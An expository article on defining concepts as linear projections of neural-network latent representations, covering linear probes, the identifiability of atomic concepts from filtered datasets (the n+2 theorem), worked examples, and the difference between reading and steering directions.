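# Compositional concepts as linear projections of latent representations

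## What does it mean to define a concept as a linear projection?

A neural network converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, which it uses to compute an output. The part of the network that computes one of these lists is called an encoder, and the list is called the input's latent representation, or embedding. We write the list as z and its length as d_z, which ranges from several hundred to many thousands in current models. Each input is a point in the latent space, the set of all possible lists of that length. The numbers are learned in training, and no engineer decides what the 212th of them should stand for. A network may therefore separate red objects from blue ones very well without anyone being able to look up "red" in its representation. To find "red" there, researchers first have to define what a concept is. One widely used definition is that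 a concept is a linear projection of z, which means a weighted sum of the numbers in z, or a few such sums side by side.

The inner product of two lists of equal length is the sum of their entry-by-entry products: ⟨a, z⟩ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₃z₃ and so on. If a = (2, 1, 0) and z = (5, 0, 2), the inner product is 10 + 0 + 0 = 10. Geometrically, it is the length of the shadow that z casts on the line through a, times the length of a, with a minus sign if the shadow falls on the opposite side of zero from a. It grows as z moves in the direction of a and stays the same as z moves at right angles to a. A linear map takes the inner product of z with several lists of weights. If these lists are the rows of a table A, then Az is the list of inner products, one for each row, so a table with two rows turns z into two numbers. A linear map cannot square the entries of z, multiply them together or apply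 thresholds to them.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe, the standard tool for finding such weights in a real network. They kept the network fixed, collected its representations at some layer together with the correct labels, and fitted a table of weights and a list of constant offsets that predicted the labels from the representations. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the test images wrong, while a probe near the end of the network got 31% wrong. Later layers make the information easier to extract with a weighted sum, though they cannot hold more information about the image than the pixels do, because each layer is computed from the one before. A low error also doesn't prove that the network learned the concept during training. When Alain and Bengio placed probes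 on an untrained network with random weights, using a small dataset of handwritten digits, the error still fell from 8% to 2%.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that meanings lie along straight lines became prominent with word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset between their vectors, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands very close to "queen". Their offsets answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical analogies. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They described an interpretation as a function from the machine's vector space to a space of human concepts, and called it "linear interpretability" when that function is linear. To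 find the concept activation vector for stripes, for example, they fit a linear classifier that separates the representations of striped things from those of random other pictures, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) then popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the general belief that features of an input are directions in a network's space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The early evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. The survey reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

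### The definition

Most of this work treats a concept as either present or absent, or ties it to one kind of model. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., NeurIPS 2024) gives a definition that covers graded concepts and any kind of data. It assumes that a function f produces each observed input x from a latent representation z, so that x = f(z). This function must be differentiable (it has no jumps or kinks) and injective, which means that two different representations never produce the same input. Because f is injective, it has an inverse, z = f⁻¹(x), which serves as the encoder. Otherwise f can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also does not assume that the entries of z are the true causes of the input, or that a person could interpret them individually.

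Under this definition, a concept is a linear map A from the d_z-dimensional latent space to a d_C-dimensional concept space. An input x with representation z satisfies the concept with valuation b when Az = b, where b is a list of d_C numbers. An atomic concept, or atom, has d_C = 1, so its map has a single row a and its valuation is the number ⟨a, z⟩. A concept whose map has several rows is a composite of the atoms in those rows.

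The distinction between a concept and its valuation can be confusing because ordinary words combine the two. Redness is an atom, and dark red and pale pink are two valuations of it. Rajendran and colleagues give "all small dark red objects" as an example of a two-dimensional concept, with a high valuation for redness in the first row and a low one for size in the second. Strictly, the two-row map is the concept, and "small dark red" specifies one value of b. The same map with a different b picks out the large pale objects.

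For a given atom a, the representations that share a valuation form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the d_z-dimensional latent space. Suppose z₀ is a representation with valuation ⟨a, z₀⟩ = b. Another representation z has the same valuation exactly when ⟨a, z − z₀⟩ = 0, which means the step from z₀ to z is at right angles to a. In two dimensions the points reached by these steps form a line, and in three dimensions they form a plane. Changing b shifts the hyperplane without tilting it, so an atom divides the latent space into parallel hyperplanes, one for each valuation.

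A composite puts several such conditions on z at once, so the representations that meet them all form the intersection of several hyperplanes. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, each row removes one dimension, leaving a flat set of d_z − d_C dimensions. If a row is a weighted sum of the others, its condition is either redundant or contradicts the rest, as when one row sets redness to 10 and another sets twice the redness to 15.

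### Two objects in three dimensions

In a three-dimensional latent space, the matrix A could have two rows, (2, 1, 0) for redness and (0, 1, 1) for size. We could apply A to the representations of a cherry and a large pink balloon.

| Object | Representation z | Redness: 2z₁ + z₂ | Size: z₂ + z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | (5, 0, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Pink balloon | (1, 1, 5) | 3 | 6 |

The cherry has valuation (10, 2) and the balloon (3, 6). The units are arbitrary, because multiplying the redness row by a hundred multiplies every redness value by a hundred without moving the sheets.

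Some changes to z leave both valuations unchanged. The vector n = (1, −2, 2) has inner product zero with both rows (2 − 2 + 0 for redness and 0 − 2 + 2 for size). Adding n to the cherry's representation gives (6, −2, 4), which still has redness 10 and size 2. Adding any multiple of n also preserves these values, so the representations with valuation (10, 2) form a straight line through the cherry. Whatever varies along that line, perhaps the gloss of the skin or the background of the picture, has no effect on this concept. In a latent space of 768 dimensions, two rows would leave 766 dimensions in which z can change without affecting the concept.

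Any step that is not a multiple of n changes at least one of the two numbers. A step of (0, 1, 0) raises redness and size by one each. Adding the redness row to the cherry gives (7, 1, 2), which has redness 15 and size 3. Size changes along with redness because the two rows are not at right angles. So the direction used to measure a concept can differ from the direction that changes only that concept.

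The example also shows where the word "projection" comes from. Rajendran and colleagues remark that one may always assume A is a projector, a map that drops each point straight onto a flat set through the origin. Here that set is the plane spanned by the two rows, which consists of all points at right angles to n. The projector P removes the part of z that lies along n. It sends both the cherry and the shifted cherry (6, −2, 4) to (4, 2, 0), and the balloon to (0, 3, 3). One can still compute the valuations from the projected points. For example, (4, 2, 0) gives redness 8 + 2 = 10 and size 2 + 0 = 2.

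In general P = A⁺A, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that is not square. When the rows are independent, A⁺ equals Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, where Aᵀ is A with its rows written as columns. Applying A⁺ to Az gives Pz, and applying A to Pz gives Az back, since AA⁺A = A. The two maps therefore divide the latent space into the same sets and differ only in how they label them. But P depends only on the plane that the rows span, and many other pairs of rows span the same plane, so one can't tell from P that one row was redness and the other size. The stacked rows are the better description for anyone who cares about the separate atoms, and Rajendran and colleagues also find them better suited to the embeddings of real models.

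### Measured valuations in a real encoder

Rajendran and colleagues tested the definition on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that embed images and captions in a shared space. Their images came from 3d-Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes of a single object in a room, where shape, scale, viewing angle and three colours vary in a known way. For each pair of shapes, they fitted a linear classifier to half of the embeddings. They then averaged the resulting vectors into a single vector a and computed ⟨a, z⟩ on the other half. In one of the two CLIP models they used, the mean valuation was 8.2 for cubes, 2.9 for cylinders, −3.6 for balls and −11.8 for ellipsoids, with standard deviations from 1.4 to 3.1. The embeddings of each shape therefore lie near a separate plane, but not exactly on it.

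The definition leaves the user to judge whether a vector deserves its name. An atom assigns each input a single number, so it must place mutually exclusive values in some order, even though nothing in the idea of shape puts cylinders between cubes and balls. Viewing angle is a clearer example. The same procedure produced a vector labelled "orientation", which gave 8.2 to scenes seen straight on, −4.9 to scenes turned 30 degrees one way and −6.6 to those turned 30 degrees the other way. As Rajendran and colleagues note, the valuation follows the absolute value of the angle, so the vector measures how far the scene has turned but hardly distinguishes the direction. Hue fitted less well than shape, and they suspect that it is not atomic, since a colour usually takes at least two numbers to describe.

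### Reading a concept is not splitting a representation

The definition covers only how to read a concept from z. It does not require z to be the sum of a redness part and a size part, although the two ideas often share a name. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three notions of linearity used in earlier work. The weakest is linear separability, where a flat boundary divides the inputs that have an attribute from those that lack it. The second treats concepts as directions. The third is additive decomposability, where the vectors for simple concepts add up to the vector for their combination.

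Linear projections can recover attributes exactly from a representation that is not a sum of one part per attribute, so a claim that an encoder has this additive structure needs separate evidence. For example, let r be an object's redness and s its size, and suppose an encoder produces z = (r, s, rs). Both attributes are atoms, and the projections (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) recover them without error. But when redness rises by one, the third entry rises by one for an object of size 1 and by five for an object of size 5. So no fixed vector represents "one unit redder", and z cannot be written as the sum of a part that depends only on redness and a part that depends only on size.

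### "And" works, "or" does not

An equation of the form Az = b can express a conjunction of conditions. For example, "redness 10 and size 2" is one equation with two rows, and each additional row adds a condition.

A linear projection cannot define the disjunction of two conditions of the form Az = b unless one condition implies the other. Consider "redness 10 or size 6". The cherry has redness 10 and the balloon has size 6, so both qualify. Any set of the form Az = b that contains two points also contains their midpoint, because a linear map sends the midpoint to the average of the two valuations, which are both b. The midpoint of the cherry and the balloon is (3, 0.5, 3.5), which has redness 6.5 and size 4 and so meets neither condition. Therefore no linear map, with any number of rows, has "redness 10 or size 6" as the set of points at one valuation.

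One could instead use the smallest flat set that contains both planes, but in this case that is the entire space. This approach is familiar from quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed in 1936 and which *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) describes as a tool for word meanings. In quantum logic a concept is a subspace, a flat set through the origin. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is the smallest subspace that contains both, and "not" is everything at right angles to a subspace. Unlike in ordinary logic, "and" does not always distribute over "or". Take three different lines A, B and C through the origin of a plane. "B or C" is the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is A. But "A and B" and "A and C" are each only the origin, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is only the origin too. A worse problem for everyday categories, as *Quantum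 Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out, is that n very slightly different examples in an n-dimensional space nearly always generate the whole space. In three dimensions, joining three almost identical cherries with this "or" would nearly always give a concept that includes every object.

Subspaces can still be useful when a network learns to produce them. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025) trained text encoders to output a subspace for each sentence instead of a single vector. They then tested how well the embeddings could be used to tell whether one sentence implies another when the second contains a negation. Standard vector embeddings scored between 49% and 69%, where chance is 50%, and the subspaces scored above 90% with no explicit training on logical operations. This is good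 evidence for training encoders to output subspaces, but it has little bearing on encoders already trained to output vectors, which are the usual case for Rajendran and colleagues' definition.

The failure of "or" is also limited. The pair of valuations is enough to determine whether an object has redness 10 or size 6, but the definition has to accept a set of valuations instead of a single b, and that step is not linear. The equation (redness − 10) × (size − 6) = 0 describes the union exactly, but it requires a product. "Not red" and "at least this red" also require a set of valuations. The first covers everything off a plane, and the second covers everything on one side of it. "At least this red" is probably closer to what people mean by "red" than any exact value.

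A probe with a threshold can express somewhat more than the bare definition. If red and small are each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, "red or small" holds whenever the two numbers add up to more than ½. But even with a threshold, a probe can't express "red or small but not both". Its weighted sum would have to be above the threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and below it for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (½, ½), where the sum would have to be both above and below the threshold.

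### Why the encoder has to be fixed

A more serious difficulty is that the definition requires only that f be injective and differentiable, which excludes almost nothing. Suppose an object with representation z has glossiness z₃ + z₁². The points of equal glossiness form curved sheets, so no atom can represent it. But we can relabel every point as w = (z₁, z₂, w₃), where w₃ = z₃ + z₁². Subtracting z₁² from w₃ recovers z₃, so x = g(w) for some function g that is also injective and differentiable. Glossiness is the third entry of w, so in the new coordinates it is an atom with a = (0, 0, 1).

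After this straightening, an attribute that used to be z₃ alone becomes w₃ − w₁² and is no longer an atom. Adding dimensions avoids this problem. If we append the values of any number of attributes to z, the longer list still identifies the input, the old atoms are still atoms, and each added attribute is linear by construction, even one as contrived as whether the picture has an even number of dark pixels. (The representations then occupy only a thin surface within the longer space, but the same may well be true of real encoders.) The statement "for some encoder, this attribute is a linear concept" therefore holds for practically every attribute and carries no information.

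In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in experiments. They studied a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a hypothetical algorithm, and they put no limit on the complexity of the matching function. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm. In practice, they obtained perfect matches to a simple grammatical task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. They also found that the matching function could be simpler the longer a model had trained. The evidence therefore lies in how simple the matching function is, and requiring it to be linear is one strict way to keep it simple.

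If f⁻¹ is a particular trained encoder, "redness is an atom" becomes a falsifiable claim. We can still change coordinates by any invertible linear map without affecting valuations, provided we change the rows to match. For example, if we stretch the third axis by a factor of two, the cherry moves to (5, 0, 4), but changing the size row to (0, 1, ½) keeps its size at 2. Lengths and angles generally do change. Whether two atoms are at right angles therefore depends on the chosen coordinates as much as on the concepts, and so does the orthogonal projector P, which is defined using right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that none of the usual forms of the hypothesis requires a notion of angle, although much of the evidence for them consists of angles.

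Even with the encoder fixed, a claim of linearity can be too vague to test. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak one, that they represent some features linearly. A single counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but defenders of the weak one can always reply that the failed feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore ask for a claim about one feature at a time, stating that weights and offsets exist that predict the feature from a particular layer of a particular model, on a particular dataset, with an average error below a specified amount.

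Whether a linear probe can recover a feature can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but with the same network and board, they were 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Someone who tested only for color would have concluded that the network does not represent the board linearly.

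Rajendran and colleagues instead give the definition content by constraining the data. They leave f unknown and use several datasets that all share it and that people have filtered for different concepts. Any alternative f would have to fit all of these datasets, and under suitable conditions this determines the valuations of the atoms up to rescaling, shifts and reordering.

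## When can atomic concepts be recovered from data?

Suppose we have a large collection of photographs and several smaller collections that people picked from it: the dark red objects, the small ones, and the ones that are both. We see only the photographs. We don't know the function f that produces them from latent representations, or the vectors that measure redness and size. Before choosing an algorithm, we need to know whether these collections contain enough information to recover the atomic concepts. If two different sets of atomic concepts would produce exactly the same collections, we can't determine which set is right, however much data or computing power we have.

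Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it up to certain stated, harmless changes. A single unsorted collection determines very little. For example, if the representations in a two-dimensional latent space follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that is the same in every direction, rotating the whole cloud by 30 degrees leaves it unchanged. A model with redness along the horizontal axis and a model with redness along an axis tilted by 30 degrees therefore predict the same photographs, equally often. The missing information has to come from the smaller collections.

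### What no dataset can fix

Adding more collections cannot remove all the ambiguity. If we apply an invertible linear map T to the latent space and replace each atom a with (T⁻¹)ᵀa, every valuation stays the same: ⟨(T⁻¹)ᵀa, Tz⟩ = ⟨a, z⟩. When f is unknown, we can also replace it with f ∘ T⁻¹, which produces the same photograph from Tz as f does from z. We don't observe z directly, so both versions fit the data equally well.

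This can change the angles between atoms, as the cherry and balloon example shows. The angle between the redness row (2, 1, 0) and the size row (0, 1, 1) is about 72 degrees. If T has these two rows and a third row (0, 0, 1), it moves the cherry from (5, 0, 2) to (10, 2, 2) and the balloon from (1, 1, 5) to (3, 6, 5). Redness is now the first entry and size the second, so the atoms are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles. Rajendran and colleagues therefore note that the angles between concepts are not identifiable. Comparing atoms by angle requires choosing an inner product on other grounds.

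If a second model fits the same data, its valuation for an atom may equal λ(⟨a, z⟩ + s), where s is any shift and λ is any number except zero. Because λ can be negative, a valuation that increases with redness in one model may decrease with redness in the other. The recovered atoms may also be in any order, and they have no names. Any part of z that doesn't affect an atom's valuation also stays unknown, because the data were not filtered on it.

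*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that results of this type describe a class of structures that fit the available data and assumptions equally well, not one true set of concepts. If people filtered photographs by ripeness, a successful method would recover ripeness, but this would not show that ripeness is a basic ingredient of the world.

### Filtering a dataset by a concept

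A person who collects dark red objects goes through the base dataset and keeps whatever looks right, and this judgement is noisy. In the model of Rajendran and colleagues, the collector perceives the value ⟨a, z⟩ + ε, where the noise ε does not depend on z, and keeps the image when the perceived value equals a target b. By Bayes' rule, the kept images have the density

p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩),

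where p is the density of the base dataset, q is the density of the noise, and ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". This is the concept conditional distribution. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the second factor is proportional to exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)²/2σ²). A composite concept contributes one such factor for each of its rows.

One can produce the same dataset by drawing images from the base dataset and accepting each with a probability that falls with its distance from the target. With a target of 10 and σ = 1, an object of redness 10 is always accepted, an object of redness 9 is accepted 61% of the time, and an object of redness 7 is accepted about 1% of the time. The average of the accepted images need not equal the target. If redness in the base dataset is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, filtering at a target of 2 with σ = 1 gives images with an average redness of only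 1, because the base dataset contains few objects as red as 2.

Earlier work in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the true causes behind data, relies heavily on interventions, in which an experimenter sets one cause to a chosen value. Painting every object red is an intervention, while picking out the red objects is only selection, and if most red objects in the base dataset are cherries, most of those selected will be cherries too. Selected data is easier to obtain because selection happens all the time without an experimenter, for example when hospitals admit patients according to the severity of their condition. A caption such as "a red flower" also selects images, on two atoms at once, which is why Rajendran and colleagues chose CLIP for their test on real images.

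### Comparing a filtered dataset with the base

The key quantity is the log-odds: the logarithm of how much more probable an image is in a filtered dataset than in the base. For a dataset filtered on one atom, dividing the two densities and taking the logarithm gives

ln p_C(z) − ln p(z) = −(⟨a, z⟩ − b)²/2σ² + constant
= −⟨a, z⟩²/2σ² + b⟨a, z⟩/σ² + constant.

The base density p has dropped out, so the theory needs no assumption about its shape. For example, the base dataset may be lopsided or clumped, and its red objects may tend to be large. The unknown function f also drops out, because moving from representations to photographs multiplies both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio. We can therefore estimate the log-odds from photographs alone by training a classifier to tell filtered images from base images.

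Now let there be n atoms, and write uᵢ for the valuation ⟨aᵢ, z⟩ of atom i. For filtered dataset e, the log-odds are

Σᵢ (−½ Mₑᵢ uᵢ² + Bₑᵢ uᵢ) + cₑ.

The matrices M and B have one row for each filtered dataset and one column for each atom. If dataset e filters on atom i, Mₑᵢ is 1/σ² and Bₑᵢ is the target valuation divided by σ². Otherwise, both entries are zero. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that log-ratios like these underlie identifiability proofs for several families of models that researchers had analysed separately.

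### The n + 2 theorem

Rajendran and colleagues prove that the atoms are identifiable, up to the harmless changes above, under five assumptions:

1. The function f is injective and differentiable.
2. No atom is a weighted sum of the others, and every atom appears in at least one filter.
3. The filtering noise is Gaussian. Its variance may differ between atoms but not between datasets.
4. M has rank n, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. There is also a list of weights v, one for each filtered dataset, such that vᵀM = 0 while every entry of vᵀB is non-zero.
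5. For any two atoms, some dataset filters on the first without the second, and some dataset does the reverse.

The fourth assumption requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets, or n + 2 datasets including the base. The matrix M needs at least n rows to have rank n, and one more for a nonzero v to satisfy vᵀM = 0. This number is usually enough. If every set of n rows of M is linearly independent and the collectors' targets are drawn at random from a continuous range, the fourth assumption holds with probability one.

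Five atoms therefore need seven datasets, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. The latent dimension does not matter because the log-odds depend on z only through the n valuations. We also don't need to know in advance how many atoms there are or which dataset filters on which atom.

An older argument, which Khemakhem and colleagues developed for the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), would require 2n + 1 datasets, or eleven for five atoms. It treats uᵢ and uᵢ² as separate unknowns, so the matrix formed by placing M and B side by side must have rank 2n. But it allows the noise variance to differ between datasets.

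Rajendran and colleagues contrast their seven datasets with the roughly 1,000 interventional datasets that causal methods would typically need in a 1,000-dimensional space. The comparison somewhat favors their approach, since causal methods aim to recover every latent variable, not just five atoms. Causal methods also don't always need that many datasets. In the causal model of *Beyond identifiability* (2026), where each environment may intervene on several variables at once, the number of environments needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of latent variables.

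### A worked case with two atoms

Let u₁ be redness and u₂ size, and let the noise variance be 1. Collectors make three filtered datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Row of M | Row of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness set | redness 10 | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Size set | size 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Joint set | redness 7, size 6 | (1, 1) | (7, 6) |

The weights v = (1, 1, −1) give vᵀM = (1 + 0 − 1, 0 + 1 − 1) = (0, 0). They also give vᵀB = (10 − 7, 2 − 6) = (3, −4), which has no zero entry, so the fourth assumption holds. For this M, the condition on B is met exactly when each atom has different target valuations in the two datasets that filter on it.

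The log-odds for the redness set are −½(u₁ − 10)² plus a constant. They peak at redness 10, and we can use the drop from the peak to work out how far an image's redness is from 10, but not whether it is higher or lower. An image whose log-odds are 2 below the peak has redness 8 or 12. If its log-odds for the size set are ½ below their peak, its size is 1 or 3, which leaves four possible combinations of redness and size.

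We can use the joint set to choose between them. If we add the log-odds for the redness set and the size set and subtract those for the joint set, the squares cancel, leaving 3u₁ − 4u₂ plus a constant that we can work out from the heights of the peaks. The pairs (8, 1), (8, 3), (12, 1) and (12, 3) give different values of 3u₁ − 4u₂ (20, 12, 32 and 24), so only one pair can match.

This calculation used the targets 10, 7, 2 and 6, which we are not given. We can set the peak of the redness set at 10, since the zero point is arbitrary, and then measure its distance from the joint set's redness target. Images at the peak for the size set all have size 2. Among them, the joint set's log-odds are highest at redness 7. At redness 10 they are lower by (10 − 7)²/2 = 4.5, so the distance is 3. We can also choose its sign.

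We can find M in a similar way, by counting dimensions. Images at the peak for the redness set form a surface with one dimension fewer than the latent space, and images at the peak for the joint set form a surface with two fewer. If we add the two log-odds, the peak has two dimensions fewer, rather than the three we would expect if the datasets had no atom in common. The two datasets must therefore share an atom.

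The general proof compares two models that fit all the data. Their log-odds must agree on every image, and differentiating the log-odds gives linear equations with coefficients from M and B. Once we have fixed the order, units and zero points, the fourth assumption ensures that these equations make the two models' valuations equal for almost every image. The valuations are continuous, so they must also be equal on the remaining images. In the example, (14, 5) and (6, −1) are ambiguous because both give 3u₁ − 4u₂ = 22 and lie equally far from the targets of the redness set and the size set. But the images around such a point are not ambiguous, so continuity determines the valuations there too.

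The assumptions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. If the joint set had the targets 10 and 2, its log-odds would be the sum of the other two plus a constant, so it would add no information. Requiring differentiability could still make recovery possible in this small example, because it rules out a reading that switches from one side of 10 to the other, which would have a kink at 10. Rajendran and colleagues expect n + 1 datasets to be enough under suitable conditions.

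### Atoms that always occur together

If every collector filters on redness and size together, each row of M is (1, 1), so M has rank 1 instead of 2. The log-odds for each dataset are then −½[(u₁ − b₁)² + (u₂ − b₂)²] plus a constant, so they depend only on the distance between the image and the target in the plane of redness and size. Rotating the plane and the targets together leaves these distances unchanged, so the pair (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 fits the data exactly as well as redness and size do. Someone who has only seen large red things and small things of other colours is in a similar position, and more examples of the same kind will not help.

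In this case, the data still identify the plane but not the two atoms within it. Other kinds of training data have the same limitation. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) finds that many prediction tasks whose weights all lie in one shared subspace identify that subspace only up to a rotation of its axes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that a classifier with enough capacity recovers the latent variables relevant to its labels up to a linear map. Linear probes can still read every atom after such a map, but the result gives no reason to expect any single entry of a network's representation to correspond to an atom.

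### The test on synthetic data

The theorem assumes that we know each dataset's distribution exactly, but a real method has only a finite number of samples. Rajendran and colleagues therefore tested a contrastive method, which learns by telling datasets apart. They drew latent representations from a mixture of three Gaussians, turned them into observations with either a linear map or a small neural network, and filtered them into n + 1 datasets of 5,000 samples each. They then trained an encoder with n outputs to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base. The last layer could combine the outputs only in the quadratic form that the log-odds take, which pushes the outputs towards the atoms' valuations.

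The table gives averages over five runs. R² is the share of the variation in the true valuations that the recovered valuations explain. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each output with one true atom and averages the strength of the correlations, so it is lower when outputs mix several atoms.

| Atoms | Latent dimension | R² (linear f) | Mean correlation (linear f) | R² (nonlinear f) | Mean correlation (nonlinear f) |
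|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

In the main experiment, with up to eight latent dimensions, R² was between 0.94 and 0.99 and the mean correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98. With three or four atoms, R² was clearly higher than the mean correlation. The network probably found the space spanned by the atoms more reliably than it found the individual atoms.

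This is a very small test. Current encoders have far more dimensions, and the data here came from the same filtering model that the theory assumes. In theory, the number of datasets needed does not depend on the latent dimension, but in the last rows, with 25 dimensions and a nonlinear f, the scores fell to 0.76 and 0.72 and varied considerably between runs. The theorem does not specify how many samples each dataset must contain.

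### Relaxing the assumptions

The fifth assumption is hard to satisfy when the same quantities affect every dataset. For example, every pendulum has a length. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the n + 2 result without this assumption. In its model, every dataset may filter on every atom, as long as some do so more tightly than others. Suppose four datasets filter on redness and size with precisions (1/σ²) of (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Subtracting the first pair from the others leaves (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which form the matrix M from the worked case, even though no dataset ignores either atom. The result still requires the rank condition and a slightly modified condition on the targets.

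Duffy and colleagues also tried the method on simulated physics. It recovered the spring constant and damping coefficient of a damped oscillator from its trajectories, with a mean correlation of 0.90 on the filtered datasets and 0.71 on the base dataset. For three models of magnetism, each with one quantity to recover, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.99. These systems are more realistic than a mixture of Gaussians, but the researchers built the datasets around chosen values of the quantities they hoped to recover or, for the magnets, around chosen temperatures. A scientist who did not know what mattered in a system would have to find suitably varied conditions some other way.

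Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop both the Gaussian noise and the linear form of concepts. Their data are divided into classes, such as sharks and turtles, and each concept is a latent variable that depends on some classes and not on others. Their main requirement, "structural diversity", is that every concept has a group of classes in which only one class has that concept, while each of the other concepts belongs to at least one of the remaining classes. They also assume that concepts are independent within a class, which Rajendran and colleagues do not need, and that the learner favours models with few links between classes and concepts.

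In return, Zheng and colleagues recover each concept that varies between classes, up to reordering and an invertible function of that concept alone. This is a weaker guarantee than recovery up to scale and shift. For example, the method could recover the cube of redness instead of redness, which keeps objects in the same order but makes equal differences in redness unequal. But the method can still recover some concepts when others fail the test. If sharks are sleek predators that live in the ocean, and turtles have shells and live in the ocean, comparing the two separates "shell" from everything that sharks have. If all dog breeds bark and have fur, however, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur. In the experiments on photographs, recovered variables seem to control the sleeve length of a pullover or the heel height of a boot, but the evidence for this is how the generated images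 look.

None of these theorems names the concepts it recovers. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) studies how many labelled examples are needed to match latent variables to named concepts, assuming that an encoder has already separated the variables up to reordering and a function of each variable alone. The method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that favours using only one. When the variables are only weakly correlated, the paper proves a bound on the number of labels that grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. In the simplest version, with a 5% chance of error, increasing the number of variables from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the bound.

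In practice, the result depends heavily on the encoder. On a synthetic dataset with ten variables, 20 labelled examples were enough for a nearly perfect match with one encoder. With another, an iVAE, the method mismatched 41% of the variables after 20 examples and 2% after 1,000. Even then, the matched variables explained only about 27% of the variation in the true concepts, because labels help identify which variable corresponds to a concept such as redness but don't improve how well the encoder measures it.

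## Is the direction that reads a concept also the one that changes it?

The vector that measures redness in a representation may also be the right one to add to make the representation redder, but that depends on the other concepts in the space. Researchers often use the same vector for both purposes in language models. They train a linear probe for a concept such as truthfulness, then add the probe's weights to the model's representations while it generates text. Changing representations in this way is called steering.

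Suppose a two-dimensional latent space has the atoms a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding a₁ to a representation raises concept 1 by ⟨a₁, a₁⟩ = 1, but also raises concept 2 by ⟨a₂, a₁⟩ = 0.6. The step (1, −0.75) raises concept 1 by the same amount and changes concept 2 by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. So the reading direction of concept 1 is a₁, and its steering direction is (1, −0.75), about 37 degrees away. The steering direction of concept 2 is (0, 1.25).

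These steering directions are the columns of the inverse of A, the matrix whose rows are a₁ and a₂. When A has fewer rows than the latent space has dimensions, we use the pseudo-inverse A⁺ instead. If the rows are independent, AA⁺ is the identity matrix, so adding column k of A⁺ raises valuation k by one and leaves the others unchanged. In the cherry example, the first column is (4, 1, −1)/9. Adding (4, 1, −1) moves the cherry from (5, 0, 2) to (9, 1, 1), which raises its redness from 10 to 19 and keeps its size at 2. Adding any multiple of n = (1, −2, 2) to this step would give the same redness and size. The first column of A⁺ is the shortest step that raises redness by one without changing size.

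The reading direction of redness depends on redness alone, but its steering direction also depends on which other concepts we hold fixed. If we add a row for gloss to A, the redness row stays the same, but the redness column of A⁺ usually changes. The two directions are parallel only if the redness row is at right angles to all the other rows. Steering also takes longer steps when atoms are similar. For two atoms of length 1 with inner product c, the steering vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 for c = 0.6 and about 7 for c = 0.99. With more atoms than dimensions, it may be impossible to change one concept alone. If the two-dimensional example had a third atom (0, 1), the step (1, −0.75) would lower concept 3 by 0.75, and only the zero step would leave both concept 2 and concept 3 unchanged.

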